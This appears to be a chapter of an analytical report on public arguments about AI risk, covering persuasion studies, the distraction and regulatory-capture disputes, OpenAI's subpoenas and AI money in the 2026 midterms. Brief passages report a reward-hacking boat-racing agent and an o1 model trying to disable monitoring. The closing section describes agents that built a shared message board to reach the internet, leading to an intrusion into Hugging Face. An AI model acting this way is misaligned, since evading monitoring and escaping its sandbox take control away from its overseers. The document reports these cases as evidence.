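When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as the debaters, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it was no longer more persuasive than the coached debaters. Across people and machines, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Whether listeners felt that a persuader had lied or made things up had almost no relation to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

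This is a problem for anyone who judges an argument about AI risk by how informative it feels. A long list of facts can act as a cue, much like a famous name, when nobody has time to check them. People can exploit this whether they want to warn or to reassure. In a debate like the one in Toronto, an opponent can at least challenge a false claim, but participants in these experiments talked only with the persuader. The experiments also used typed conversations between strangers. LeCun and Bengio spoke aloud and were well known, so they may have moved people in other ways.

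Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2025 that facts persuade best, but they measured opinions, while campaigners want action. Their finding may therefore not conflict with the advice to campaigners to tell stories about children. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues noted that in earlier work, conversations packed with information had been less effective at getting people to take political action. But in their own test with a charity, AI used concrete facts about what a gift would achieve and raised donations by about three times as much as professional canvassers did. The donors were giving away part of a £1 bonus, so the result may not apply to harder decisions.

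The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and they could no longer detect any effect from the human persuaders. Kestin and Soares surveyed their audience only on the night of the event, so the six-point rise at Harvard may have been just as short-lived.

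## Accusations that warnings distract or serve hidden interests

Many attacks on warnings about AI do not dispute the danger. Melanie Mitchell complained in Toronto that talk of extinction distracts from harms AI is already causing, which could be right even if the warning were true. Other critics say the people giving the warnings want rules that would hurt their competitors. Researchers have tested the first charge in experiments, and anyone can check part of the second against the text of the laws.

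### The distraction charge

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 and began warning the public about AI. That month Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, replied that people should recognise "when sci-fi is dressed up as science" and concentrate on today's problems. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, Alex Hanna, a sociologist of AI, and the linguist Emily Bender listed some of those problems, including wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, discrimination in housing and health care, and software that underpays workers. They accused AI companies of using talk of extinction to draw regulators' attention to imaginary scenarios.

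Nature's June 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* suggested that the idea of an all-powerful machine makes governments compete to develop AI, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulation. The editorial said the idea also lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* adds that the fears of wealthy countries can crowd out attention to harm elsewhere, such as the misinformation that Kenya suffered even before language models.

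None of this shows that extinction is unlikely. Hanna and Bender argue for that separately, comparing language models to "enormous Magic 8 Balls" that cannot reason. The claim that they cannot reason is hard to maintain now that AI has reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

### What Hoes and Gilardi found

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings of extinction make people worry less about present harms. They ran three preregistered online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

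Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about the existential risks of AI, one about its immediate harms and one about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

Participants then rated possible outcomes on capability (how likely AI was to cause the outcome or be capable of causing it), likelihood (the chance of it happening within ten years) and impact (how significant it would be if it happened).

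| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability, existential risks | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
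| Capability, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, immediate harms | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means that chance alone would rarely produce an effect that large, and the usual threshold is 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses, so they corrected the P values for the number of comparisons, as OpenAI did in its biology study.

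Reading about extinction made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI could cause it. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms also rose, though only one rise was clearly more than chance. The seventh fell: in the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger third experiment did not reproduce this fall. A rough calculation from its published figures puts the true effect between a fall of 0.2 points and a rise of 0.4. Hoes and Gilardi write in the text that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is therefore more accurate than their title.

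The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* reports that respondents worried much more about present risks than future catastrophes. They thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than catastrophes, and more likely to do so, but rated the impact of both about equally. If people give job losses an eight or nine, a ten-point scale leaves them little room to rate extinction higher.

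The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or deepfakes, but they did not test the effect of months of such coverage.

### Money, front pages and hearings

A person can worry about deepfakes and extinction at once, but newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures can hold only so many hearings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulatory attention.

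*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) also finds little evidence that warnings of catastrophe distract institutions from present harms. In 2024 Governor Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, which addressed catastrophic risks. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Searches for AI ethics did not fall, nor did funding for organisations that work on it. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in advanced AI development, but readers can check the laws.

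These examples show that governments did not stop addressing present harms, but not how much more they would have done if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real, since removing biased data from a training set may do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. They defend the UK's 2023 summit's focus on existential risk as natural for an international meeting.

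Arvind Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist who reviewed California's expert report, once made the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. He thinks that campaigners on safety and on ethics have often benefited from each other's work since Biden's order, despite their reluctance to cooperate.

### Sacks, Clark and regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulated industry, or one firm in it, shapes the rules to its own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI "czar", accused Anthropic of pursuing it.

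He was responding to *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, an essay by Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy (Clark, 2025). It compared humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom, turns on the light and finds real creatures instead of a pile of clothes. The essay contained some evidence. In 2016 Clark and Dario Amodei, both then at OpenAI, had described an AI agent that was meant to win a boat race but drove in circles, repeatedly setting itself on fire, because that scored more points. Anthropic had also found in tests that its latest model showed more signs of recognising its own situation. But the image of a creature "coming to life" went well beyond either finding.

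Clark also accused some people of spending "tremendous amounts of money" to convince the public that AI was just a tool. He did not name them or say why their argument was wrong.

On 14 October, Sacks wrote on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reports that he also held the company "principally responsible" for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups.

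That last claim is doubtful. Illinois and Colorado passed AI laws before Anthropic released a product. Scott Wiener wrote both of California's main bills, and Anthropic asked him to weaken the first. It did endorse the second, SB 53, and opposed a ten-year federal ban on state AI laws, which the Senate rejected 99–1.

The claim about start-ups is easier to check. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He slightly overstated the exemption, because a smaller company that trains a large enough model still has some duties. But very few start-ups train models that large, and Anthropic, with annualised revenue of $7 billion, had to meet the law's full requirements.

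Amodei's other main argument was weaker. He wrote that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic because tens of thousands of them were its customers. But the charge of regulatory capture concerns start-ups that train rival models, not customers that build apps on Anthropic's model. He also listed Anthropic's government contracts and areas of agreement with President Trump, which may have reassured the White House but have no bearing on whether SB 53 favours Anthropic.

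A more careful critic could say that Anthropic already published much of what SB 53 requires, so the law was less of a burden for it than for a rival that published nothing. This advantage is real but small, and it does not make disclosure a bad rule.

There is also little sign that the fear is an act. Clark and Amodei's post about the boat appeared years before they had Anthropic to promote. Sacks could still reply that people may sincerely believe in a danger and also welcome rules that benefit them.

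Others in the argument also had interests. The investor Reid Hoffman, who called Anthropic "one of the good guys", said his firm had invested in it (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*). Elon Musk, who endorsed Sacks, ran a competing AI company.

The dispute resumed in August 2026, after Sacks left his post. The investor Gavin Baker said on a podcast that people he trusted had heard Amodei predict that Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. Anthropic called this "complete and utter nonsense". Nobody outside those conversations can check Baker's account, so it should count for very little.

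Baker also complained that Amodei's warnings had turned the public against AI and made business harder for the whole industry. If so, the warnings also hurt Amodei's own company, which makes them a poor way to seek an advantage unless they hurt its rivals more.

By this time Sacks was objecting to a federal agency that would test and approve models. He called it "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that license drivers, and predicted long queues. This is a better argument than the one about SB 53, because a newcomer with little money may not survive a long wait. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, answers that San Francisco regulates restaurants closely and still has more than 3,000 of them. But opening a restaurant costs far less than training a frontier model, so the comparison shows only that regulation and competition can coexist. Amodei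 rightly said that the effect depends on what the regulation contains, so people can judge whether a rule favours large companies by reading it.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

Non-profit groups have faced similar suspicion. In August 2025 a sheriff's deputy came to the home of Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, with a subpoena (a legal order to hand over evidence) from OpenAI. Encode, a non-profit with three staff, had co-sponsored SB 53 and criticised OpenAI's plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Encode also received a subpoena, according to Krietzberg's *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield* (2025). In *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025), NBC News counted at least seven non-profit critics that had received subpoenas.

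OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Musk and suspected that he was behind some of its critics. It asked Encode who its funders were and whether it had any contact with Musk. *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* reports that OpenAI also asked for all documents and communications about SB 53 or the bill's "potential impact on OpenAI".

Calvin waited until Newsom had signed SB 53 to describe this publicly. In a post that Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in *OpenAI #15*, Calvin said he had not wanted to distract from the bill. He believed OpenAI had used the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics, and said Musk had neither funded Encode nor had anything to do with SB 53. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, denied the accusation and said the subpoenas were part of preserving evidence for the case, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation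 advocates with subpoenas*.

Kwon's explanation fits the questions about Musk, since a company being sued may reasonably ask whether its opponent is paying others to attack it. It fits the request about SB 53 less well, because a safety bill had no obvious connection to Musk's lawsuit. But lawyers often ask for more than they need, and the request does not prove that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone. OpenAI had won at trial against Musk by May 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026), but that result does not show why it sent the subpoenas.

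The subpoenas were a burden, whatever OpenAI intended. Encode found lawyers who worked for free, which Calvin said saved it thousands of dollars or more. *OpenAI thinks Elon Musk funded its biggest critics* reports that Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, another recipient, complained that insurers had refused to cover his group because of news about the subpoena. Small groups that expect such burdens may speak less, and legislators would then hear fewer objections, including any that were correct.

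Even proof that Musk had paid for Encode's campaign would not have changed the text of SB 53 or its likely effects. But it would have given legislators good reason to distrust any claim by Encode that they could not verify.

### When an interest matters

A speaker's interests matter because they can change how often the speaker would warn when there is no danger. Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous. An engineer with nothing to gain would warn in 90% of cases where such a model was dangerous and 10% of cases where it was safe. The warning is nine times as likely if the model is dangerous, so the legislator's estimate should rise to 50%. If the engineer's employer profits from alarm, and this would lead the engineer to warn in 60% of the safe cases, the estimate should rise only to about 14%. If the engineer would warn in every case, it should stay at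 10%.

Even in the last case the estimate does not fall below 10%, because a speaker's interest can make their testimony worthless without making the opposite claim true.

Evidence that others can check depends much less on who presents it. Andreessen Horowitz had invested in AI companies when it pointed out that SB 1047 set no minimum cost for fine-tuning, but anyone could read the bill and see that the firm was right. The interest still matters in one way, because people with something to gain may publish only the evidence that helps them. Readers can correct for this by looking for what was left out.

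Every side has interests that could bias its claims. Anthropic's unpublished reasons for thinking a model dangerous deserve less weight because the company may gain from rules it can easily meet or from looking powerful. Meta's assurances also deserve less weight, as do those of investors, some of whom later paid for attack advertisements against Alex Bores, a New York legislator. ControlAI, Encode and the Center for AI Safety depend on donors who believe the danger is serious, and would find it hard to announce that it was not. Researchers who work on present harms also compete for grants and attention, which is a reason to check the charge that warnings distract, but not to reject it.

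Statements that go against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight. One example is OpenAI's report that its o1 model had tried to disable monitoring in a test.

### What a resignation proves

People who give something up to issue a warning are more credible, because someone who does not believe the warning has little reason to make a sacrifice for it. Hinton's departure from Google made his warnings more credible in this way, and campaigners have cited it ever since. Swoboda and colleagues write that he left mainly so that he could criticise Google freely, but Hinton said at the time that he wanted to discuss AI's dangers without having to consider the effect on Google, and that the company had acted responsibly.

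Hinton's departure removed an obvious conflict of interest, but at 75, with a secure reputation, he probably gave up less than a younger employee would have. Jacob Coxon had more to lose when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, since he reportedly left before his shares in the company had vested, or become fully his. That makes it hard to claim that he was trying to raise Anthropic's value. He could have had other motives, such as a quarrel at work or the wish for a public role, but nothing in the public accounts suggests that either explains his decision.

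Resigning at a personal sacrifice is good evidence that someone is sincere, but sincere people can be wrong. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, so he was well placed to say whether they were racing each other and how they treated objections from staff. Documents or other employees could confirm such claims. His experience gave him much less of an advantage in judging whether AI will kill everyone, because that depends on systems nobody has built.

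Resignations are also a biased sample of what insiders think, because someone who leaves in protest makes the news, while a colleague who saw the same evidence and was not alarmed does not. Those who stay are not neutral either, because they have salaries and shares to protect. Some of them may share the fear but believe they can do more good inside. A legislator who hears from someone like Coxon can ask him which facts changed his mind, then ask his former employer for the records.

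## The campaign against Alex Bores and the 2026 midterm elections

In 2026, people with a financial interest in AI rules tried to persuade voters. Two networks of political committees, one wanting light regulation and the other stricter safeguards, spent more than $100 million between them on the midterm elections. They spent the most on Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly who was running for the US House of Representatives in Manhattan.

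### The RAISE Act and its sponsor

Bores had sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's bill on frontier models. According to Popular Information's *The AI industry’s $100 million play to influence the 2026 elections*, the version that the Legislature passed in 2025 required the largest AI companies to publish security protocols, report serious safety incidents to the state attorney general, and ensure that their models did not create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of more than $1 billion in economic losses. The bill therefore combined disclosure duties like those in California's SB 53 with a limit on dangerous models like SB 1047's. New York later enacted an amended version.

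Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, launched in August 2025. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. The network wants a single set of national AI rules that overrides state laws, and in November it pledged to keep Bores out of Congress. According to Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor*, the network called this retaliation for his bill and promised to "aggressively oppose" politicians elsewhere who did something similar.

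The approach came from the cryptocurrency industry. In 2024, a crypto super PAC called Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars punishing candidates who opposed the industry and helping potential allies (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Bores was a good person to make an example of because he had written a prominent bill and, as one of five candidates for an open seat, had none of an incumbent's advantages.

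The network's largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm had campaigned against SB 1047. Each gave $25 million, according to Stan (2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, and his wife Anna were also among the largest donors. Published totals for the network vary because some include pledges. Fox News' *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* reports that the network raised more than $125 million in 2025, whereas The Texas Tribune (2026) reports more than $50 million by the end of that year.

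The rival network, Public First, supports stricter safeguards. Former members of Congress Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, lead it. Its non-profit arm, Public First Action, has raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News. Sledge reports that Anthropic prohibited the use of its money on elections, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, separately gave the network $1 million.

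Anthropic's condition restricts the network less than it appears to. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reports that Public First Action moved nearly $10 million in one quarter to a super PAC that spent heavily on Bores. All of that money may have come from other donors, but if Anthropic pays for a group's non-election work, the group can spend more of its other donations on candidates.

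### What the advertisements claimed

Leading the Future released its first two television advertisements in December 2025. In the one against Bores, the network claimed that he would empower "dysfunctional bureaucrats" to regulate AI. His bill would have given officials some power, since the attorney general's office would have received reports and enforced a safety standard, but calling those officials dysfunctional is a matter of opinion.

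The network also predicted that this would "crush innovation" and "cost New York jobs". The bill covered only the largest companies and mostly required them to publish and report information, so it is hard to believe that it would have crushed innovation, though its ban on unreasonable risk could have delayed a model's release.

The campaign also made a claim about AI risk, that the rules would "fail to keep people safe". This may have been true, since a company can publish a protocol, report every incident and still release something dangerous. But that would be a reason for a stronger law, and Leading the Future wanted lighter regulation.

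Finally, the network said that Bores was "backed by groups funded by convicted felon Sam Bankman-Fried", the founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Popular Information judges this inaccurate. The only connection was that Bores had received donations from people associated with effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that Garry Tan had invoked against SB 1047, and that Bankman-Fried had given money to effective altruist groups before his arrest.

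The other advertisement supported Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, and did not mention AI. Gold reports in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* that it called him a "Trump conservative" and referred only to American technology investment in the race to beat China. Leading the Future also said that Gober had defended President Trump as a lawyer, but he had actually represented a pro-Trump super PAC of Elon Musk's.

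A super PAC focused on AI has good reason to leave AI out of its advertisements, because it wants its candidate to win and voters in a Republican primary cared more about Trump than about frontier models. But a Texan who voted for Gober because of that advertisement had made no judgement about AI, and a politician who later cites his victory as support for light regulation is attributing to those voters a view they did not express.

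Public First and its allies spent about twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent opposing him, but journalists wrote more about the cost of their advertisements than about the wording. Bores replied to the attack by saying that a "handful of AI billionaires" were angry because he dared to stand up to them. The donors were billionaires, and the network had said openly that it opposed him because of his bill, but his reply gave voters no information about whether the bill would work.

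The two networks sometimes backed the same candidate. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, a Republican running for governor of Florida. Public First also advertised for him, citing his apparent opposition to a federal override of state AI laws, according to the Arizona Capitol Times (2026). Donalds later came out in favour of state regulation, which confirmed Public First's description of him and meant that Leading the Future had backed an opponent of its main policy.

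### Adding up the money

Reporters have published several spending totals for the Bores race. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) gives the largest. A post-election report from NDTV Profit gives a lower figure for the pro-Bores side because it counts only Public First.

| Reported by | For Bores | Against Bores | Whose spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogelberg | $19 million | $8 million | all AI super PACs on each side |
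| Politico | over $18 million, about $12 million of it from Public First | $8 million | all AI super PACs on each side |
| NDTV Profit | $15 million | $8 million | Public First and Leading the Future |
| Sledge | $21.3 million for and against together | | Public First and Leading the Future |

The figure of about $27 million is the sum of Rogelberg's two numbers. Stan puts Leading the Future's spending at slightly over $8.1 million. Subtracting that from Sledge's total leaves about $13 million for Public First, which is between Politico's and NDTV Profit's estimates. The remaining difference may come from filing dates or from what each reporter counted as spending on the race. Other groups that favour regulation supplied the remaining several million dollars. By coincidence, Leading the Future also spent about $27 million across all its primaries, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees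 spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

Rogelberg's title is imprecise about who paid. Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and Anthropic had barred the use of its donations for elections. Outside the AI industry, former New York mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million in support of Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman in the race.

### Three polls and a primary

In March 2026 both networks sent polls of the race to Transformer for its article *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*. The other leading candidates were Jack Schlossberg, a member of the Kennedy family, and George Conway, whose campaign had commissioned its own poll.

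| Candidate | Public First's poll | Leading the Future's poll | Conway campaign's poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 11% |
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | – |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 25% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | – |

If the two networks' pollsters each interviewed 500 people, chance alone would be unlikely to produce a gap of more than about four points in Bores's support. The gap was nine points, so the pollsters must have done something differently, such as choosing other respondents, calling at another time or describing the candidates first. They also seem to have treated undecided voters differently, since the four candidates' combined support is 70% in Public First's poll and only 53% in Leading the Future's.

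Campaigns choose which polls to release. Donors and voters in a crowded race want to know who can win, so a poll that shows a candidate ahead is persuasive whether or not it is accurate. Carson told Transformer that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million on smearing Bores, "and the result is that he's leading the primary". One poll could not show that the attacks had caused his lead, and prediction markets at the time had Lasher well ahead.

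Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote. Bores came second and Schlossberg a distant third. Nathan Calvin of Encode, one of the groups OpenAI had subpoenaed, credited the backlash with lifting Bores from single digits to "within a few thousand votes" of a seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

The backlash is one possible explanation. Others are that Bores's supporters spent more than $18 million on him and that people who had never heard of him in 2025 got to know him during the campaign. We don't know how he would have done without the attacks, so the effect of Leading the Future's $8 million could have been positive, negative or close to zero. Adam Kovacevich, head of the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Politico that supporters of regulation were trying to spin an embarrassing loss. According to Rogelberg, Lasher had been expected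 to beat Bores anyway.

The attack on Bores did little to advance the policy it was meant to serve, whatever its effect on the vote. Lasher, who won, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supported a moratorium on new data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser who was about to join OpenAI, wrote that it was not crazy to argue that Leading the Future should have backed Bores.

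### Why the win rates mislead

By NDTV Profit's count, voters elected 41 of the 48 congressional candidates whom Leading the Future backed in the midterms, or 85%. Public First had 10 winners out of 17, or 59%. Two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided at the time. PBS News' *Scott Colom wins Senate election in Mississippi* (2026) reports that the Republican senator Cindy Hyde-Smith has since lost one of them to Colom, which leaves the count at 41. A win in the other would raise it to 42, or 87.5%.

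Leading the Future spent much of its money on candidates in safe seats, who would have won without it, so its higher win rate does not show that it was better at persuading voters. Suppose a network backs 40 candidates who each have a 98% chance of winning and eight who each have a 25% chance. It can expect about 41 winners out of 48 even if its advertisements have no effect. If its rival backs five near-certain winners and 12 candidates who each have a 45% chance, the rival can expect about 10 winners out of 17. These chances are invented, but they reproduce both networks' results with no persuasion on either side.

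Fairshake's actual figures follow the same pattern. Its spokesman claimed a success rate of about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, and 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half its money went to losing candidates.

The AI networks mostly stayed out of close races in November. Just before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections. Leading the Future's biggest exception was South Carolina, where two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham. Her opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. Some Republicans backed by Public First also lost. The winners it backed included Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047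 and SB 53, and Manny Rutinel, who had worked on Colorado's AI law.

Money may matter more in primaries, where voters know less about the candidates and cannot choose by party. A network's spending in a primary can sometimes decide who will represent a safe district, and the candidate's easy win in November would then hide that effect. By July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future supported had won their primaries and one had lost, according to CNBC. Every candidate Public First supported had won except Bores. But both networks could choose candidates who were already likely to win, so these records are also weak evidence that their spending changed the results.

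A better test would compare each candidate's result with a forecast made before the spending began. It would be better still for a network to list similar races, spend in a randomly chosen half and compare the results, but no donor is likely to agree to leave half the allied candidates unsupported.

Electing a candidate backed by Leading the Future does not always advance the group's policy. Many of its candidates had little record on AI. One of its main beneficiaries, the Utah Democrat Ben McAdams, says that AI "could also destroy our kids" and wants federal guardrails.

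### What voters said about AI

In NBC News's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, report that 23% called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor. But Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster at Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option", driving 1% of votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

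The two results may be compatible. A voter who rates issues one at a time can call the economy, corruption, petrol prices and data centres all major factors, but will probably not choose data centres when asked which issue mattered most. Many people therefore cared (the 56%), but few cared about AI more than anything else (the 1%). CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* describes the same combination, with data centres a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue.

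Opposing a data centre is also different from fearing AI. In an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% opposed one in their community. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, a Talking Points Memo article by the researchers who ran the survey, gives people's reasons in their own words. The environment was the most common, at 28%, while 15% mentioned noise and other effects on their quality of life, 13% expressed broad distrust of AI and its makers, and 10% mentioned utility bills. A politician who cites these voters as opponents of superintelligence or supporters of the RAISE Act would be misrepresenting most of them.

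Voters chose to limit data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot contests on the same day. Those votes were only about data centres, so they are the clearest evidence of what people wanted.

### Data centres or a national swing?

Democrats did very well in November. ABC News' *Democrat Colom flips Mississippi Senate seat* (2026) reports that Colom's win was their eighth gain in the Senate. Campaigners for regulation quickly took the results as a verdict on AI. Carson called them "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

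Graham's loss is weak evidence that the industry's money repelled voters, because other causes could explain it. The president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and The Straits Times' *US midterms* notes that voters were also angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran. The swing against Republicans was large enough to defeat many of them whatever they thought of data centres, including many whom an AI network had backed.

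The August survey gives some support to the data-centre explanation. Among people who opposed a local data centre, 48% planned to vote for the Democratic candidate for the House and 25% for the Republican. Opposition remained linked to voting Democratic after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. But voters often take their views from the party they already prefer. Democratic candidates had spent months attacking data centres, so some people may have opposed them because they had already decided to vote Democratic. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.

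Opposition to data centres probably added to the Democrats' margin and may have settled some close contests, but it does not seem to have driven the national result. If it had, Republicans who turned against data centres should have done better than those who did not. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new ones, and he still lost, though voters may not have believed him, since his opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called it a pause "in name only". CBS News found that most Republicans opposed a new data centre in their area but still voted predominantly for Republicans.

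### What a voter can find out about the money

Federal law requires super PACs to report their donors, and journalists used those reports to identify Andreessen, Horowitz and Brockman. A voter who saw the attack on Bores had to trace the money through two committees. Think Big, the committee behind the attack, got most of its money from Leading the Future, whose own filings named the donors. Committees on the other side included the Jobs and Democracy PAC and the Defending Our Values PAC, whose names don't reveal a connection to AI.

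Some donors stay hidden for longer. In May The Intercept (2026) described "pop-up" super PACs, which groups create so close to a vote that their donors are not reported until after it. Public First Action, as a non-profit, generally does not have to name its donors, so the public does not know who supplied the nearly $10 million it moved to a super PAC. On the other side, Leading the Future sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, according to a summary of Sledge's analysis in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). A watchdog group alleges that this broke disclosure rules, but the allegation is unproven.

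Non-profits can also pay for issue advertising, which praises or criticises a politician's policies without asking anyone to vote. Anthropic's donations could presumably fund these ads. Voters learn even less about paid influencers. In *Senate Democrat's new bills would restrict AI-powered ads and paid influencers*, Tani (2026) reports that campaigns pay millions of dollars for unlabelled posts, and that Senator Adam Schiff has proposed requiring labels. Tani's examples come from California races and do not involve either AI network.

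Better disclosure would help voters decide how far to trust claims they cannot check. It would not have shown that the Bankman-Fried claim was wrong, because that depended on who had given money to Bores, not on who had paid for the advertisement. Heavy press coverage of the Bores race probably made the donors better known than any filing could have, and both sides then used the donors' names in their attacks.

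### Legislators who were never attacked

Kovacevich told Rogelberg that these campaigns are partly a signal to other politicians. Leading the Future was warning them that anyone who led a push for regulation without the industry's input would become a target, while Public First was assuring them that such a person would get help.

A threat like this can deter someone who thinks an attack is unlikely. Suppose a state legislator believes there is a 5% chance that sponsoring an AI bill will lead to $8 million of advertising against her. She will probably go ahead if she cares deeply about the bill, but if it is one of 30 she might sponsor, she may choose another. No advertisement would run and no candidate would lose, so the effect would not appear in spending reports or win rates.

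The visible evidence suggests that the threat weakened after June. An anonymous source familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico they thought the group was unlikely to repeat the kind of attack it made on Bores. Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million after OpenAI staff protested. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his election after publicly attacking AI super PACs. The White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. Calvin said that politicians no longer seemed afraid of the network, though Encode wants them to believe that.

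Opponents of regulation have one lasting advantage in the US Senate, where 41 senators can block most bills because, as Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election, most bills need 60 votes. A network that is friendly with a few dozen senators, or has made them nervous, may therefore be able to block regulation without persuading the public.

Public First's promise of help raises the same concern. A legislator who sponsors a safety bill in the hope of $15 million in help has not judged the evidence any better than one who drops such a bill out of fear. Researchers could look for both effects by comparing the bills legislators sponsor when facing a close primary with those they sponsor after announcing their retirement.

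## The AI agent intrusions of 2026 and the response to them

Before July 2026, legislators who asked for evidence that a developer could lose control of an AI system mostly got simulations, forecasts and arguments. Then OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If evidence shapes judgements of AI risk, people should have changed their minds afterwards by about as much as the facts justified.

### From a missing file to a break-in

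The trouble started on 8 May with an ordinary training exercise. OpenAI asked an agent to complete a spreadsheet using files on the internet, but had accidentally given it no way to reach them. The agent tried to reach the internet through a server that supplied agents with software, and failed. Four days later another agent left a note on that server asking whoever had a missing file to upload it. Other agents found notes like this and added their own. By the end of the month they had a working message board and a way onto the internet.

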